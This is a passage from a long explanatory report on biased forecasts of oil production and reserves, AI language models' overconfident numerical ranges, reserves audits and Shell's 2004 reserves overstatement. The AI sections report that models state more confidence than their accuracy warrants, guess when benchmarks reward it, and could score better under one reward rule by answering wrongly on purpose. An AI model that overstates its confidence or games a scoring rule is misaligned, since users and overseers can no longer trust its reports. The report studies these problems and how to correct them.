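| 10 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.68 |

The second method multiplies each of the company's three estimates by its own factor. After four years, the factors are 0.42 for the low estimate, 0.79 for the central and 0.99 for the high. The high estimates needed almost no correction, but the low ones were more than twice as high as they should have been.

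If a company forecasts 20 million barrels over four years, with a range of 15 to 25 million, the first method gives a central figure of 15.9 million barrels and a range of 6.2 to 22.6 million. This method does not use the company's range. The second method also gives a central figure of 15.9 million, with a range of 6.4 to 24.8 million.

The second method should do better if the companies' ranges contain useful information, because a company that gives one field a wider range than another is saying that field is harder to predict. But when Nesvold and Bratvold tested the factors on fields they had left out of the calculation, the two methods scored almost the same, so the companies' low and high figures added almost nothing to their central one. One possible reason is that companies sometimes make the low and high cases by slightly adjusting the base case. With only 71 fields, though, the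 test could have missed a little information in the ranges.

After the researchers removed the average bias from the detailed models' forecasts, both corrected forecasts were only slightly better than the one built from the production curves of abandoned fields.

The corrections also work less well if the bias changes. When Nesvold and Bratvold applied factors calculated from fields that started production by 2013 to later fields, the ranges improved greatly, but production was still well below the corrected central forecast. Factors from smaller fields worked well on larger ones.

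### Looking for warning signs

A general correction lowers good forecasts along with bad ones, so it would be better to know in advance which fields will fall short. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, used several machine-learning methods to test whether 16 features of the same 71 fields could predict which would fall short or have poor forecasts. The features included size, water depth, reservoir complexity, the number of appraisal wells relative to the field's area, and the oil price two years before the decision. None of the methods did better than assuming that every field would behave like the average one.

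Reservoir rock quality was a possible exception, with a p-value of about 0.01. But if none of 16 independent features mattered, there would still be a 15% chance of at least one result that strong. The Directorate also updates its descriptions of rock quality as fields produce, so these descriptions may partly reflect disappointing production.

With about 70 fields, this test could miss a modest effect, and it included no data on incentives, staff or modelling methods. It still casts doubt on explanations that people offer after a forecast fails, such as an unusually complex reservoir, because many complex reservoirs met their forecasts and many simple ones didn't.

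Forecasters' own opinions of their forecasts may not help either. In an earlier worldwide study by Nandurdikar and Wallace (2011), 75% of project teams rated the quality of their production forecasts "good" or "excellent". Nesvold and Bratvold point out that those teams' projects met their forecasts no more often than the others.

### Early production and total recovery

A company could be wrong about how fast a field will produce oil in its first four years and still be right about its reserves. The Norwegian averages fit that description, because average cumulative production had caught up with the original forecasts by about the tenth year.

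Part of the catching up came from spending that the forecasts did not include. Companies drilled extra wells and redeveloped the better fields, while some of the worst fields closed. If a field reaches its original target only after a second round of investment, that doesn't show the original forecast was right. The ranges also stayed too narrow throughout. Only about half of the outcomes fell inside them between the fourth and tenth years, and at least a quarter were always below the low estimate.

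Timing also matters to a field's investors, because at a discount rate of 8.5% a year, a barrel produced in ten years is worth 44% as much as one produced today. Nesvold and Bratvold discounted production in this way and found that fields delivered 24% less value than forecast over their first four years. The shortfall was 31% when they included late starts, so most of it came from low production after the fields had opened.

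For total recovery, the best comparison is between the reserves estimated at approval and those estimated after production starts. Carstens (2021), in *BAD NEWS*, reports that the consultant Anders Wittemann compared the two for about 40 Norwegian fields that had opened since 2010. On average, the estimates at approval were almost 20% higher than the later ones. Since these were supposed to be best estimates, upward and downward revisions should have roughly balanced.

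But the total for all the fields went up. Upgrades, mostly from four fields, added 860 million barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that counts gas by its energy content), while downgrades removed 690 million. The average field shrank because Wittemann gave every field equal weight. Some of the growth in the total came from new investment. At Edvard Grieg, one of the four fields, wells that were probably not in the original plan added about 50 million barrels.

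According to GEO ExPro's *The size of small fields tends to be overestimated*, the fields that shrank were mainly those with less than 100 million barrels. Wittemann suggests that companies may have drilled too few appraisal wells in those fields. This result and the finding that size doesn't predict bias can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. A small field could lose most of its reserves while its early production falls short by no more than a large field's.

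Official statistics are more encouraging. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Evaluation of reserve growth* looked at discoveries that companies had not yet decided to develop as of 2005. Among those they later developed, estimates of recoverable oil nearly doubled. Companies developed 28 of the 62 discoveries, according to OE Digital's *More to play for on NCS*. They are more likely to develop a discovery if its estimate rises, so these 28 are not a fair sample, but they show that estimates can be much too low.

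National reserve growth is even weaker evidence of cautious estimates. The agency, now called the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, reports in *Discovered resources* that oil reserves grew by about 1,050 million cubic metres (6.6 billion barrels) in ten years, before subtracting production. The largest contribution came from new developments such as the giant Johan Sverdrup field, which add to reserves even if nobody changes an estimate.

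### Estimates made before drilling

Exploration provides a quicker test, because a well soon shows whether there is oil and roughly how much. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* compare companies' predictions with the size of their discoveries.

| Predictions | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| In applications for licences, 8th to 14th licensing rounds | 2.2 times |
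| Before drilling, 1990–1997 | 2.5 times |
| Before drilling, 1998–2007 | 2.5 times |
| Before drilling, 2007–2016, oil | 1.4 times |
| Before drilling, 2007–2016, gas | 2.1 times |

In the first group, only two discoveries in ten fell within the predicted range. In the last period, 58% of oil discoveries were within it, 36% were below and 6% were above. For gas, 47% were within the range, 37% were below and 16% were above. The Directorate warns that the improvement for oil may be smaller than it looks, because the last study counted each drilling target separately while earlier ones counted whole wells. The sizes after drilling are also estimates.

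The Directorate suspected that companies might exaggerate in licence applications for strategic reasons, so it also studied predictions made just before drilling, when the company already had its licence. The overestimate in those predictions was no smaller. A team might still exaggerate to persuade its own managers to pay for the well, but it would then be expected to inflate the chance of finding oil or gas too, and the companies underestimated that chance.

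The two errors can nearly cancel out in a risked figure. Suppose a company gives a prospect a 20% chance of holding 100 million barrels, when it has a 40% chance of holding 45 million. The risked volumes are 20 million and 18 million barrels, so the forecast looks almost right, but the company is planning for a field more than twice as large as the one it would find.

*Recommended practices in exploration assurance* (Bond, Citron and Weaver, 2022) combines 14 sets of results from around the world and finds the same tendency to overestimate as in Norway. In the Norwegian licence applications it examines, many predictions were ten times too high and some were nearly a hundred times too high. *Prospect risk and benchmarking report*, by the energy consultancy Westwood, finds that 78% of discoveries were smaller than the central estimate and 28% were smaller than the low estimate, rising to 45%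 in areas with little previous drilling.

### Recent evidence and its limits

Little of the work since 2024 adds new measurements. *Bias and uncertainty* (2024) says that projects deliver 83 barrels for every 100 promised, but that figure comes from Nandurdikar and Wallace's 2011 study. At a 2025 conference covered in JPT's *Optimism Trap*, a geologist from the Brazilian company Petrobras again warned of discoveries 10 to 100 times smaller than forecast. Setså's *Improving production forecasts* (2025) describes new digital tools that the Norwegian operator Aker BP uses to forecast faster, but the fields will need several years of production before anyone can check the ranges.

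Confidentiality is one reason for the lack of new measurements. Outsiders can't repeat the two Norwegian studies without the Directorate's permission. Bratvold took part in both, and Equinor paid for the later work. There are still some reasons to trust the results. As an operator, Equinor has little to gain from a finding that operators forecast badly. The submitted forecasts were almost identical to the companies' internal plans for the 12 fields where the researchers could compare them. The Directorate's separate exploration studies also found ranges that were too high and too narrow.

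### What this means for an AI adviser

Norwegian operators gave a low, central and high figure for each field, backed by expert teams and elaborate models, yet about half of the outcomes fell outside their ranges. An AI adviser could use the same format and be no better calibrated. Ryder Scott (2020), a firm that evaluates reserves, notes that its profession has turned to machine learning partly to reduce bias, but that biased assumptions can still get in. The format is useful because someone can compare the adviser's ranges with the outcomes and correct its later ranges.

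## Checking AI ranges against the truth

An oil company may wait ten years to find out whether a production range was right. Researchers can test a language model in an afternoon by asking it for ranges on hundreds of questions with known answers and counting how often the ranges contain those answers. In three such tests since late 2025, the ranges contained the right answer too rarely, but the size of the shortfall varied widely.

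### Three tests

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The answers were due to come out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main version of the test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% range.

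No model's ranges contained the true answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The ranges also contained the true answer less often when it was a larger number. For answers between 1 and 10, most models were above 80%, but for answers above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. An oil field's production is a much smaller number in millions of barrels than in barrels, so the choice of unit might matter, though nobody has tested that.

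Some of the questions were probably too easy. A model could have looked up the answers to two of the three examples the paper gives. One asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, and they had agreed on $300 billion in November 2024. The other asks for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025.

FermiEval is the powers-of-ten benchmark that Epstein and colleagues used to compare stated ranges with token probabilities. Its 500 test questions come from a school science competition. The three commercial models tested were small and are now old, and their 99% ranges contained the truth only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher probability barely changed this coverage. GPT-4o-mini's was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

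The worst results come from Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the answers from raw survey, health and job-market data so that models couldn't repeat a published figure. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%.

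Letting the models reason for longer made their ranges wider but didn't significantly improve coverage. The comparison is imperfect because some models answered fewer and easier questions at low effort. At that setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions because it used its whole token allowance on reasoning. In QuantSightBench, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

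Web search also had mixed effects. Hobor and colleagues gave it to four models on 25 questions from each data set, and the answers got worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by half, but that was on only 32 questions and could be chance. In QuantSightBench, search improved the ranges, especially those of the weaker models. News archives often contain a recent value of the quantity asked about, whereas a search for an unpublished statistic is more likely to find a similar figure for a different group of people. An adviser looking up an undeveloped oil field would have the same trouble.

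### Why the results differ so much

The three tests used ranges with different probabilities, so their coverage figures aren't directly comparable. The last column below instead shows how much wider the ranges should have been, assuming that errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the range.

| Test | Stated probability | Coverage | Correct width ÷ actual width |
|---|---|---|---|
| News forecasts, best model | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
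| News forecasts, worst model | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Powers of ten, average | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Population statistics, best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
| Population statistics, worst result | 95% | 9% | 17 |

The differences remain large, and the difficulty of the questions probably explains much of them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of difficulty using questions with known probabilities. The researchers told 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They checked the stated chances against US life tables.

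The models gave their guesses an average 34% chance of being within 1 year of the right answer, when the true chance was 10%. For being within 20 years, they gave an average of 81%, when the true chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but not by enough. Psychologists call this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*. Because of it, the same model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on which questions the tester picks.

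The wording of the questions may have further lowered the scores for population statistics. At least some questions asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a survey percentage. The intervals that statisticians publish usually cover only the error from surveying a sample instead of everyone. A model that imitated them would give a very narrow range, even if it had little idea of the percentage. An engineer who asks for a "confidence interval" could get the same kind of answer. It is safer to ask for a low figure that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding.

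Asking for a specific probability also helps. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% out of their instructions, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

Models can do much better when there is a good reference class. In the life-expectancy test, the five reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, and their answers were right 54.2% of the time. Their training data may have included the life tables, which would be like giving an estimator the production records of thousands of similar fields.

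### Later models and engineering questions

Newer models are generally better calibrated, though not always. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on their multiple-choice questions. The gap fell from 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.11 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6. For the larger Opus models, it rose from 0.12 to 0.14 before falling to 0.07. The one human tester had the smallest gap, 0.05, but one person is a very small sample.

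A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a much smaller open model on 300 questions that took several steps to answer. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration error was 0.248, compared with 0.125 for the open model.

The test closest to reservoir engineering is *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to rate their confidence in their answers about water science and engineering. GLM-4-32B gave the top rating on 81% of the questions and was overconfident in most cases. A DeepSeek model gave the top rating on 71%, and was close to calibrated at the higher ratings but underconfident at the lower ones. The models rated whole answers, so the results don't show how well either would estimate numerical ranges.

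*CausalDS* (2026) did test ranges on technical work. It gave AI agents data to analyse and asked for a 95% range for the average effect of some action. Every model's ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and for most models it was much less. In 27% of the misses, the central estimate was wrong. Most of the other misses had a good central estimate but too narrow a range, which is overconfidence without optimism. Having an AI adviser calculate its range may therefore not make the range wide enough, because these agents could run calculations and their ranges were still too narrow.

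An estimator with two wells has to combine a few data points with general knowledge. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) studied a statistical version of this problem, using a language model's knowledge to supplement 20 or 50 data points. For two of the methods tested, the 90% ranges contained between 16% and 85% of the true values, depending on the data set, method and number of points. Rewording the question did not make the model's errors more independent than repeating it word for word.

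*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that the prior estimates of six leading models were still worth about five samples of real data. They would therefore help someone with two samples a great deal and someone with two hundred very little.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is a poor target, because an adviser could reach 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges for four fields out of five and useless narrow ones for the fifth. The *interval score* avoids this by adding a range's width to a penalty for missing the truth. Lower scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, which treats errors as ratios, the formula is:

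**Score = ln(high ÷ low) + (2 ÷ α) × miss**

Here α is the stated chance that the truth falls outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and the penalty multiplier is 10. The miss is ln(low ÷ truth) if the truth is below the range, ln(truth ÷ high) if it is above, and zero if it is inside.

The example field's 80% range was 12.5 to 62.3 million barrels assuming an open fault, and 5.2 to 51.3 million allowing for a sealed one. If the field produces 8 million barrels, the first range scores 6.1, which is its width of ln(62.3 ÷ 12.5) = 1.61 plus a penalty of 10 × ln(12.5 ÷ 8) = 4.46.

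| Outcome | Score, 12.5–62.3 | Score, 5.2–51.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The field produces 8 million barrels | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| The field produces 30 million barrels | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Average, if the fault has a 40% chance of being sealed | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Average, if the fault is certainly open | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The narrower range scores better when the field produces 30 million barrels, so an estimator who ignored the fault can come out ahead on a single field. Over many fields like this one, the wider range gets the better score. But if the fault is certain to be open, the extra width makes the score worse.

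The multiplier of 10 means that estimators score best, on average, by reporting their honest range. Lowering the bottom of an 80% range slightly always widens the range by that amount, but it reduces the penalty by ten times that amount when the truth is below the range. Lowering the bottom is therefore worthwhile only while the truth has more than a one-in-ten chance of being below it, so the best place for the bottom is the true P90. The best place for the top is P10, for the same reason.

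Qin and Andriushchenko used this log score with 90% ranges, for which the multiplier is 20. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3. Without any misses, its ranges would have needed high ends about 1,500 times their low ends to score that badly, so most of the score almost certainly came from misses. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide but still missed about a third of the answers, which suggests that many of the ranges were in the wrong place.

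### Using past misses to widen new ranges

If an AI adviser's ranges are consistently too narrow, its users can widen them without changing the model. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for this. Suppose a company knows how much nine old fields produced and wants reliable 80% ranges for new ones.

1. Give the adviser the early data for each old field, without the outcome, and ask for an 80% range.
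2. Work out the factor by which each range would have to stretch at both ends to just reach the truth. If the range was 20 to 40 million barrels and the field produced 50 million, the factor is 1.25. If the truth was well inside, the factor is below 1.
3. Sort the nine factors. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5. Only five of the nine original ranges contained the truth.
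4. Take the factor in position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 1.8.
5. Divide the low end of each new range by 1.8 and multiply the high end by 1.8. A range of 12.5 to 62.3 million barrels becomes 6.9 to 112 million.

This works because, if the new field is no different in kind from the nine old ones, its factor is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. In eight of those places, it is no larger than 1.8, so the stretched range contains the truth. This holds however the adviser produced its ranges, and whether or not the errors follow a bell curve.

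Epstein and colleagues tested the method by measuring the misses on 500 questions and applying the correction to another 500. Coverage rose to almost exactly the stated level. The average interval score improved by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

Hobor and colleagues also got close to 95% coverage for most groups of questions, by widening each range in proportion to its original width. They describe the new ranges as 2 to 5 times as wide. But by their published formula, the new range reaches 2 to 5 times the full original width on *each side* of the central estimate, making it 4 to 10 times as wide, which fits the table above better. They recommend at least 15 known answers per group, but the usual formula needs at least 19 for a 95% range.

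Very wide ranges may not be useful. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), language models graded writing and reasoning, and several conformal methods turned the grades into 90% ranges. The two methods that most reliably reached 90% coverage gave the widest ranges. On the harder reasoning tasks, these ranges were often more than 3.8 points wide, which covers almost all of the 1-to-5 grading scale.

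A small set of past cases also makes the correction uncertain. With nine old fields, there is a one-in-ten chance that the corrected ranges will contain the truth for fewer than 63% of new fields. With 99 old fields, the 63% threshold rises to about 75%.

### When new questions don't resemble old ones

Conformal prediction assumes that the old and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody could tell the old from the new by their difficulty. This assumption is less likely to hold for advice based on sparse evidence, for several reasons.

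Companies learn the final production only of fields they develop, and they tend to develop the ones with good rock and plenty of data. A field with two wells and a possible fault may never be developed. If it is, its total production may remain an estimate for decades, so the "known answer" is itself partly an estimate. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) studied this problem in seismic and groundwater imaging. A model that learns what the subsurface looks like from older reconstructions inherits their overconfidence about features that the survey can't detect. New survey data can't reveal the mistake because they contain no information about those features.

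An AI adviser's training data may include information about the old fields. If so, its ranges for them will be better than its ranges for new fields, and a correction based on the old fields will be too small. A new version of the model may also need a new correction. Even the Norwegian correction factors for human forecasts, described earlier, worked less well on later fields.

An adviser's ranges could reach 80% coverage overall and still be too narrow for fields with sparse data, just as the diagnostic model described earlier was right on average but overconfident when it had little evidence. A company could calibrate the sparse fields separately, but it would then have fewer past cases to use.

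The adviser's confidence may not show which group a field belongs to. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) added uncertainty warnings to medical questions and found that no model's confidence fell meaningfully. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident throughout, while GPT-4o was overconfident.

### Why are models overconfident?

One popular explanation is that tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking a hard exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a student should always guess. Their follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), develops the argument further.

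During initial training, some facts appear too rarely for a model to learn. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training. The porosity of a small oil field, mentioned in one old report, is the same kind of fact. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models using benchmarks, and most of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Only one did, and the credit was minimal.

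They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models and a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each wrong answer cost one point, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. With penalties of three or nine points stated in the question, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

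The experiment shows that different scoring would reward caution, but not that the usual scoring caused the overconfidence. The argument also concerns whether to answer at all. An accuracy benchmark ignores any range or probability attached to an answer, so it doesn't directly reward narrow ranges. Accuracy scoring also doesn't explain why models are *under*confident on easy questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, and that real answers can express degrees of doubt instead of just answering or abstaining.

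Human raters may also be partly responsible. Developers train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. This preference could explain narrow ranges too, because they sound more expert. It would also fit the finding in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) that 75% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt.

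Michael and colleagues suggest a cause that doesn't depend on rewards, which is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions. This predicts the pattern they found, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. They add that a model may lack relevant knowledge without detecting the gap. This would be true of an AI adviser or a human estimator that had never considered a sealed fault.

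Epstein and colleagues propose that a model draws on only part of its own distribution at a time. This fits the flat coverage in FermiEval, since asking for 99% instead of 90% makes little difference if the model never uses the tails. But the theory fits the newer models less well. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their ranges when asked for a higher probability, but not by enough.

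These causes could all operate together. Norwegian oil companies' forecasts were also overconfident, and AI benchmarks didn't cause that, so changing the benchmarks probably won't be enough to fix overconfidence in AI systems.

### Training models to state uncertainty

A more direct approach is to reward a model for stating the right confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this reward:

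**Reward = c − (q − c)²**

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability of being correct. The squared term is the *Brier score*. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27.

Some scoring rules, such as the *log score*, reward honest probabilities but set no upper limit on the penalty. The log score penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, an honest answer at 50% confidence averages 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer averages 0.25, so the deliberately wrong answer, still at zero, does worse.

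*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model trained on the log score alone was almost perfectly calibrated but got only 0.01% of its answers right. Rewarding only correct answers gave 21% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.49. The reward that Damani and colleagues used gave 19% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.19.

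Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to learn how much its evidence could support. They compared the results with those from training that rewarded only correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Calibration error, six other question sets |
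|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions (second row), which gives some support to the guessing explanation. On familiar questions, calibration error fell because the model got more of them right. Calibration training barely reduced accuracy (third row), but only part of the improvement in calibration carried over to new kinds of question.

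Similar training helps with forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested several such rewards on 965 questions that the models had not seen in training. All reduced both the Brier score and calibration error.

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) deals with estimates of quantities instead of single probabilities. A model makes several predictions of the same quantity, and the method rewards the whole set for being close to the truth and suitably spread out. Suppose the truth is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8. The 8 is furthest from the truth, but removing it lowers the set's score by 0.36, while removing the 3 lowers it by only 0.11 because the 4 is also below the truth. The method therefore rewards the 8 more than the 3.

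This improved calibration and accuracy in predicting how much memory a program would use and how well a molecule would dissolve. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and each program-prediction task had about 6,000 training examples.

No company has 6,000 oil fields with two wells, one seismic survey and a known total production. But a company could train or recalibrate an AI adviser on quantities it will learn sooner, such as the thickness of oil-bearing rock in the next well. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that some of the improvement would carry over to estimates of a field's total production, but nobody has measured how much.

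## Having someone else check the estimate

A company can't compare a new field's estimated range with its actual production for years, but lenders and investors want some assurance sooner. They often get it from a *reserves audit*, in which a qualified reviewer examines someone else's estimate and gives an opinion on whether the methods are sound and the result is reasonable. An audit can catch a misused definition, a missing document or an arithmetic mistake in time to correct it. It can't test calibration, because the auditor doesn't know how much oil the field will produce either.

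### What the auditor examines

The Society of Petroleum Engineers first published standards for these audits in 1977. Harrell (2009), in *SPE Estimating and Auditing Standards*, explains that a 2007 revision clarified how the oil industry's use of "audit" differs from an accountant's. The society's board approved the current version in June 2019 to match the new PRMS, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Reserves Committee Wraps Active Year*. Goodnight Midstream's *Expedited Motion for Reconsideration* (2024), a filing in a New Mexico dispute about an oil field, includes extracts from that version. The standards are voluntary, and the society doesn't punish anyone for ignoring them.

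Ryder Scott's *Reserves Audits* describes an audit as a review of the data and of the geological and engineering procedures used in a detailed study, as of a specific date. The auditor also checks whether the company has classified its oil correctly. In the example field, the auditor would ask for proof that the company had approved the development, look for documents supporting the recovery factor, and ask whether the low estimate allows for a sealed fault.

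An auditor may look at much less than the whole company. Ryder Scott lists five options:

| What the reviewer covers | What the client receives |
|---|---|
| Procedures only | Comments on the methods, with no opinion on quantities |
| New discoveries and the largest revisions | An opinion letter |
| New discoveries and a third of the reserves each year | An opinion letter |
| The largest fields, making up 80% of the reserves | An opinion letter |
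| Every property | An opinion letter |

A reviewer must cover at least 80% of the value of a company's assets to call the work an audit of the whole company. Someone who reads only that a company had its reserves "audited" can't tell what kind of review it paid for.

An audit also differs from a fresh estimate. A consultant making a fresh estimate works from the well logs and seismic survey to a new range, while an auditor starts with the company's range and works backwards through the choices that produced it. An audit is usually quicker, but the auditor may anchor on the company's geological model because it is the first one they see.

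### Who may do it

Under the 2019 standards, an auditor normally needs at least ten years of practical experience in petroleum engineering or production geology. The auditor must have been in charge of estimating reserves for at least five of those years. Auditors also need a relevant degree or a professional licence, and they should turn down work they aren't qualified for. The standards recommend continuing education on many subjects, including the dangers of relying on software without fully understanding its internal calculations.

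These rules select for experience, which was an uncertain guide to skill in the seismic experiments described earlier.

The independence rules for outside consultants are more specific. Neither the consultant nor the consultant's firm may normally:

- hold a material financial interest in the client or its properties
- lend to the client, borrow from it or guarantee its debts
- be one of its directors, officers or main shareholders
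- accept a fee that depends on the result of the audit

Consultants may sell the same client other engineering services if they disclose them. The client also pays for the audit, so a consultant who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be agreeable, even if the fee is fixed.

Many companies use their own staff as auditors. They can't be independent, so the standards ask for objectivity instead. An in-house auditor should belong to a group that answers to senior management or the board and takes no part in investment decisions. The auditor should also be free to report any irregularity to senior management or the board. The standards suggest that companies consider excluding these auditors from bonuses tied to reserves. A company that gives such bonuses to its estimators, auditors or managers should disclose them whenever it reports reserves to outsiders.

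### What "reasonable" means

The auditor usually states its conclusion in a sentence or two of a standard letter. One such letter, published by SM Energy, covers the proved reserves of Civitas, another American producer, at the end of 2025. The auditor found that Civitas's methods complied with SEC regulations and that its estimates were "in the aggregate, reasonable within the established audit tolerance guidelines of 10 percent". According to the letter, the 10% comes from the Society of Petroleum Engineers' auditing standards.

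The 10% limits the gap between the company's estimate and the auditor's, not the gap between either estimate and what the field will actually produce. Allowing for a sealed fault, the example field has a best estimate of 17.7 million barrels and an 80% range of 5.2 to 51 million. There is only about an 8% chance that production will fall within 10% of the best estimate, so a reader who takes "reasonable within 10 percent" to describe how much oil the field will produce will be badly misled.

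Because the tolerance applies to reserves "in the aggregate," large disagreements about individual fields can cancel out. Suppose a company claims 60 million barrels in one field and 40 million in another, and the auditor estimates 45 million and 50 million. The company is 33% above the auditor on the first field and 20% below on the second, but the totals are 100 million and 95 million, well within the tolerance. Agreement on the total may be enough for an investor in the whole company, but not for a bank lending against the first field.

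### Why agreement proves little

Suppose two estimators study the same field. Each makes some errors of their own, and both make some errors in common because they use the same seismic survey, the same textbook and the same older field as a guide to recovery. When we subtract one estimate from the other, the common part disappears:

**(truth + shared error + own error₁) − (truth + shared error + own error₂) = own error₁ − own error₂**

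The gap between the two estimates therefore contains no information about the shared error. Suppose the errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 30% of the true value for the shared error and 5% for each estimator's own error. The two estimates will differ by less than 10% of the true value about 84% of the time, but each will be within 10% of the true value only about 26% of the time.

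If the company and its auditor both assume that oil can cross the fault in the example field, they can agree exactly on a low estimate that is much too high.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because two estimates that differ by a factor of two can't both be nearly right. The company could make disagreement possible by having the auditor write down scenarios and a rough range before seeing the company's. An auditor who brings production records from other fields is also more likely to find a shared error than one who repeats the calculation.

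### How Shell overstated its reserves

Between January and May 2004, the oil company Shell announced that 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent did not meet the SEC's definition of proved reserves. That was about 23% of the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) describes how this happened. Shell settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the account is the regulator's, but it quotes many of the company's internal documents.

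The pressure came from the *reserves replacement ratio*, which is the proved reserves a company adds in a year divided by the amount it produces. A company with a ratio below 100% is using up its reserves faster than it replaces them, and investors watch the ratio closely. Shell's ratio had lagged behind its competitors' for several years, and in 1997 the company set up a team to examine, among other things, whether its reporting was too conservative.

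The team considered switching every field to the deterministic methods that American companies used, but warned in one document that "published total proved reserves may not benefit significantly". Shell decided against the switch partly for that reason. Instead, in 1998, it changed the rule only for "mature" fields, generally those that had produced more than 30% of their expected reserves. Their proved reserves would now equal the "expectation" volume, which is close to a best estimate.

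In the first version of the example field, this change would raise proved reserves from 60 million barrels to about 95 million without any new data. At Shell, it accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves added in 1998, and more than 1.2 billion barrels by 2001. Some local units, particularly in Nigeria, hadn't done the analysis needed to justify the increase. Shell's only public explanation was one sentence in its 1998 annual report: "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998."

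As a mature field produces, the range of its reserves estimates can legitimately narrow, and proved reserves should then move closer to the best estimate. But Shell told its staff to make the two equal, even if uncertainty remained.

| Year | Replacement ratio, as reported | Replacement ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 182% | 134% |
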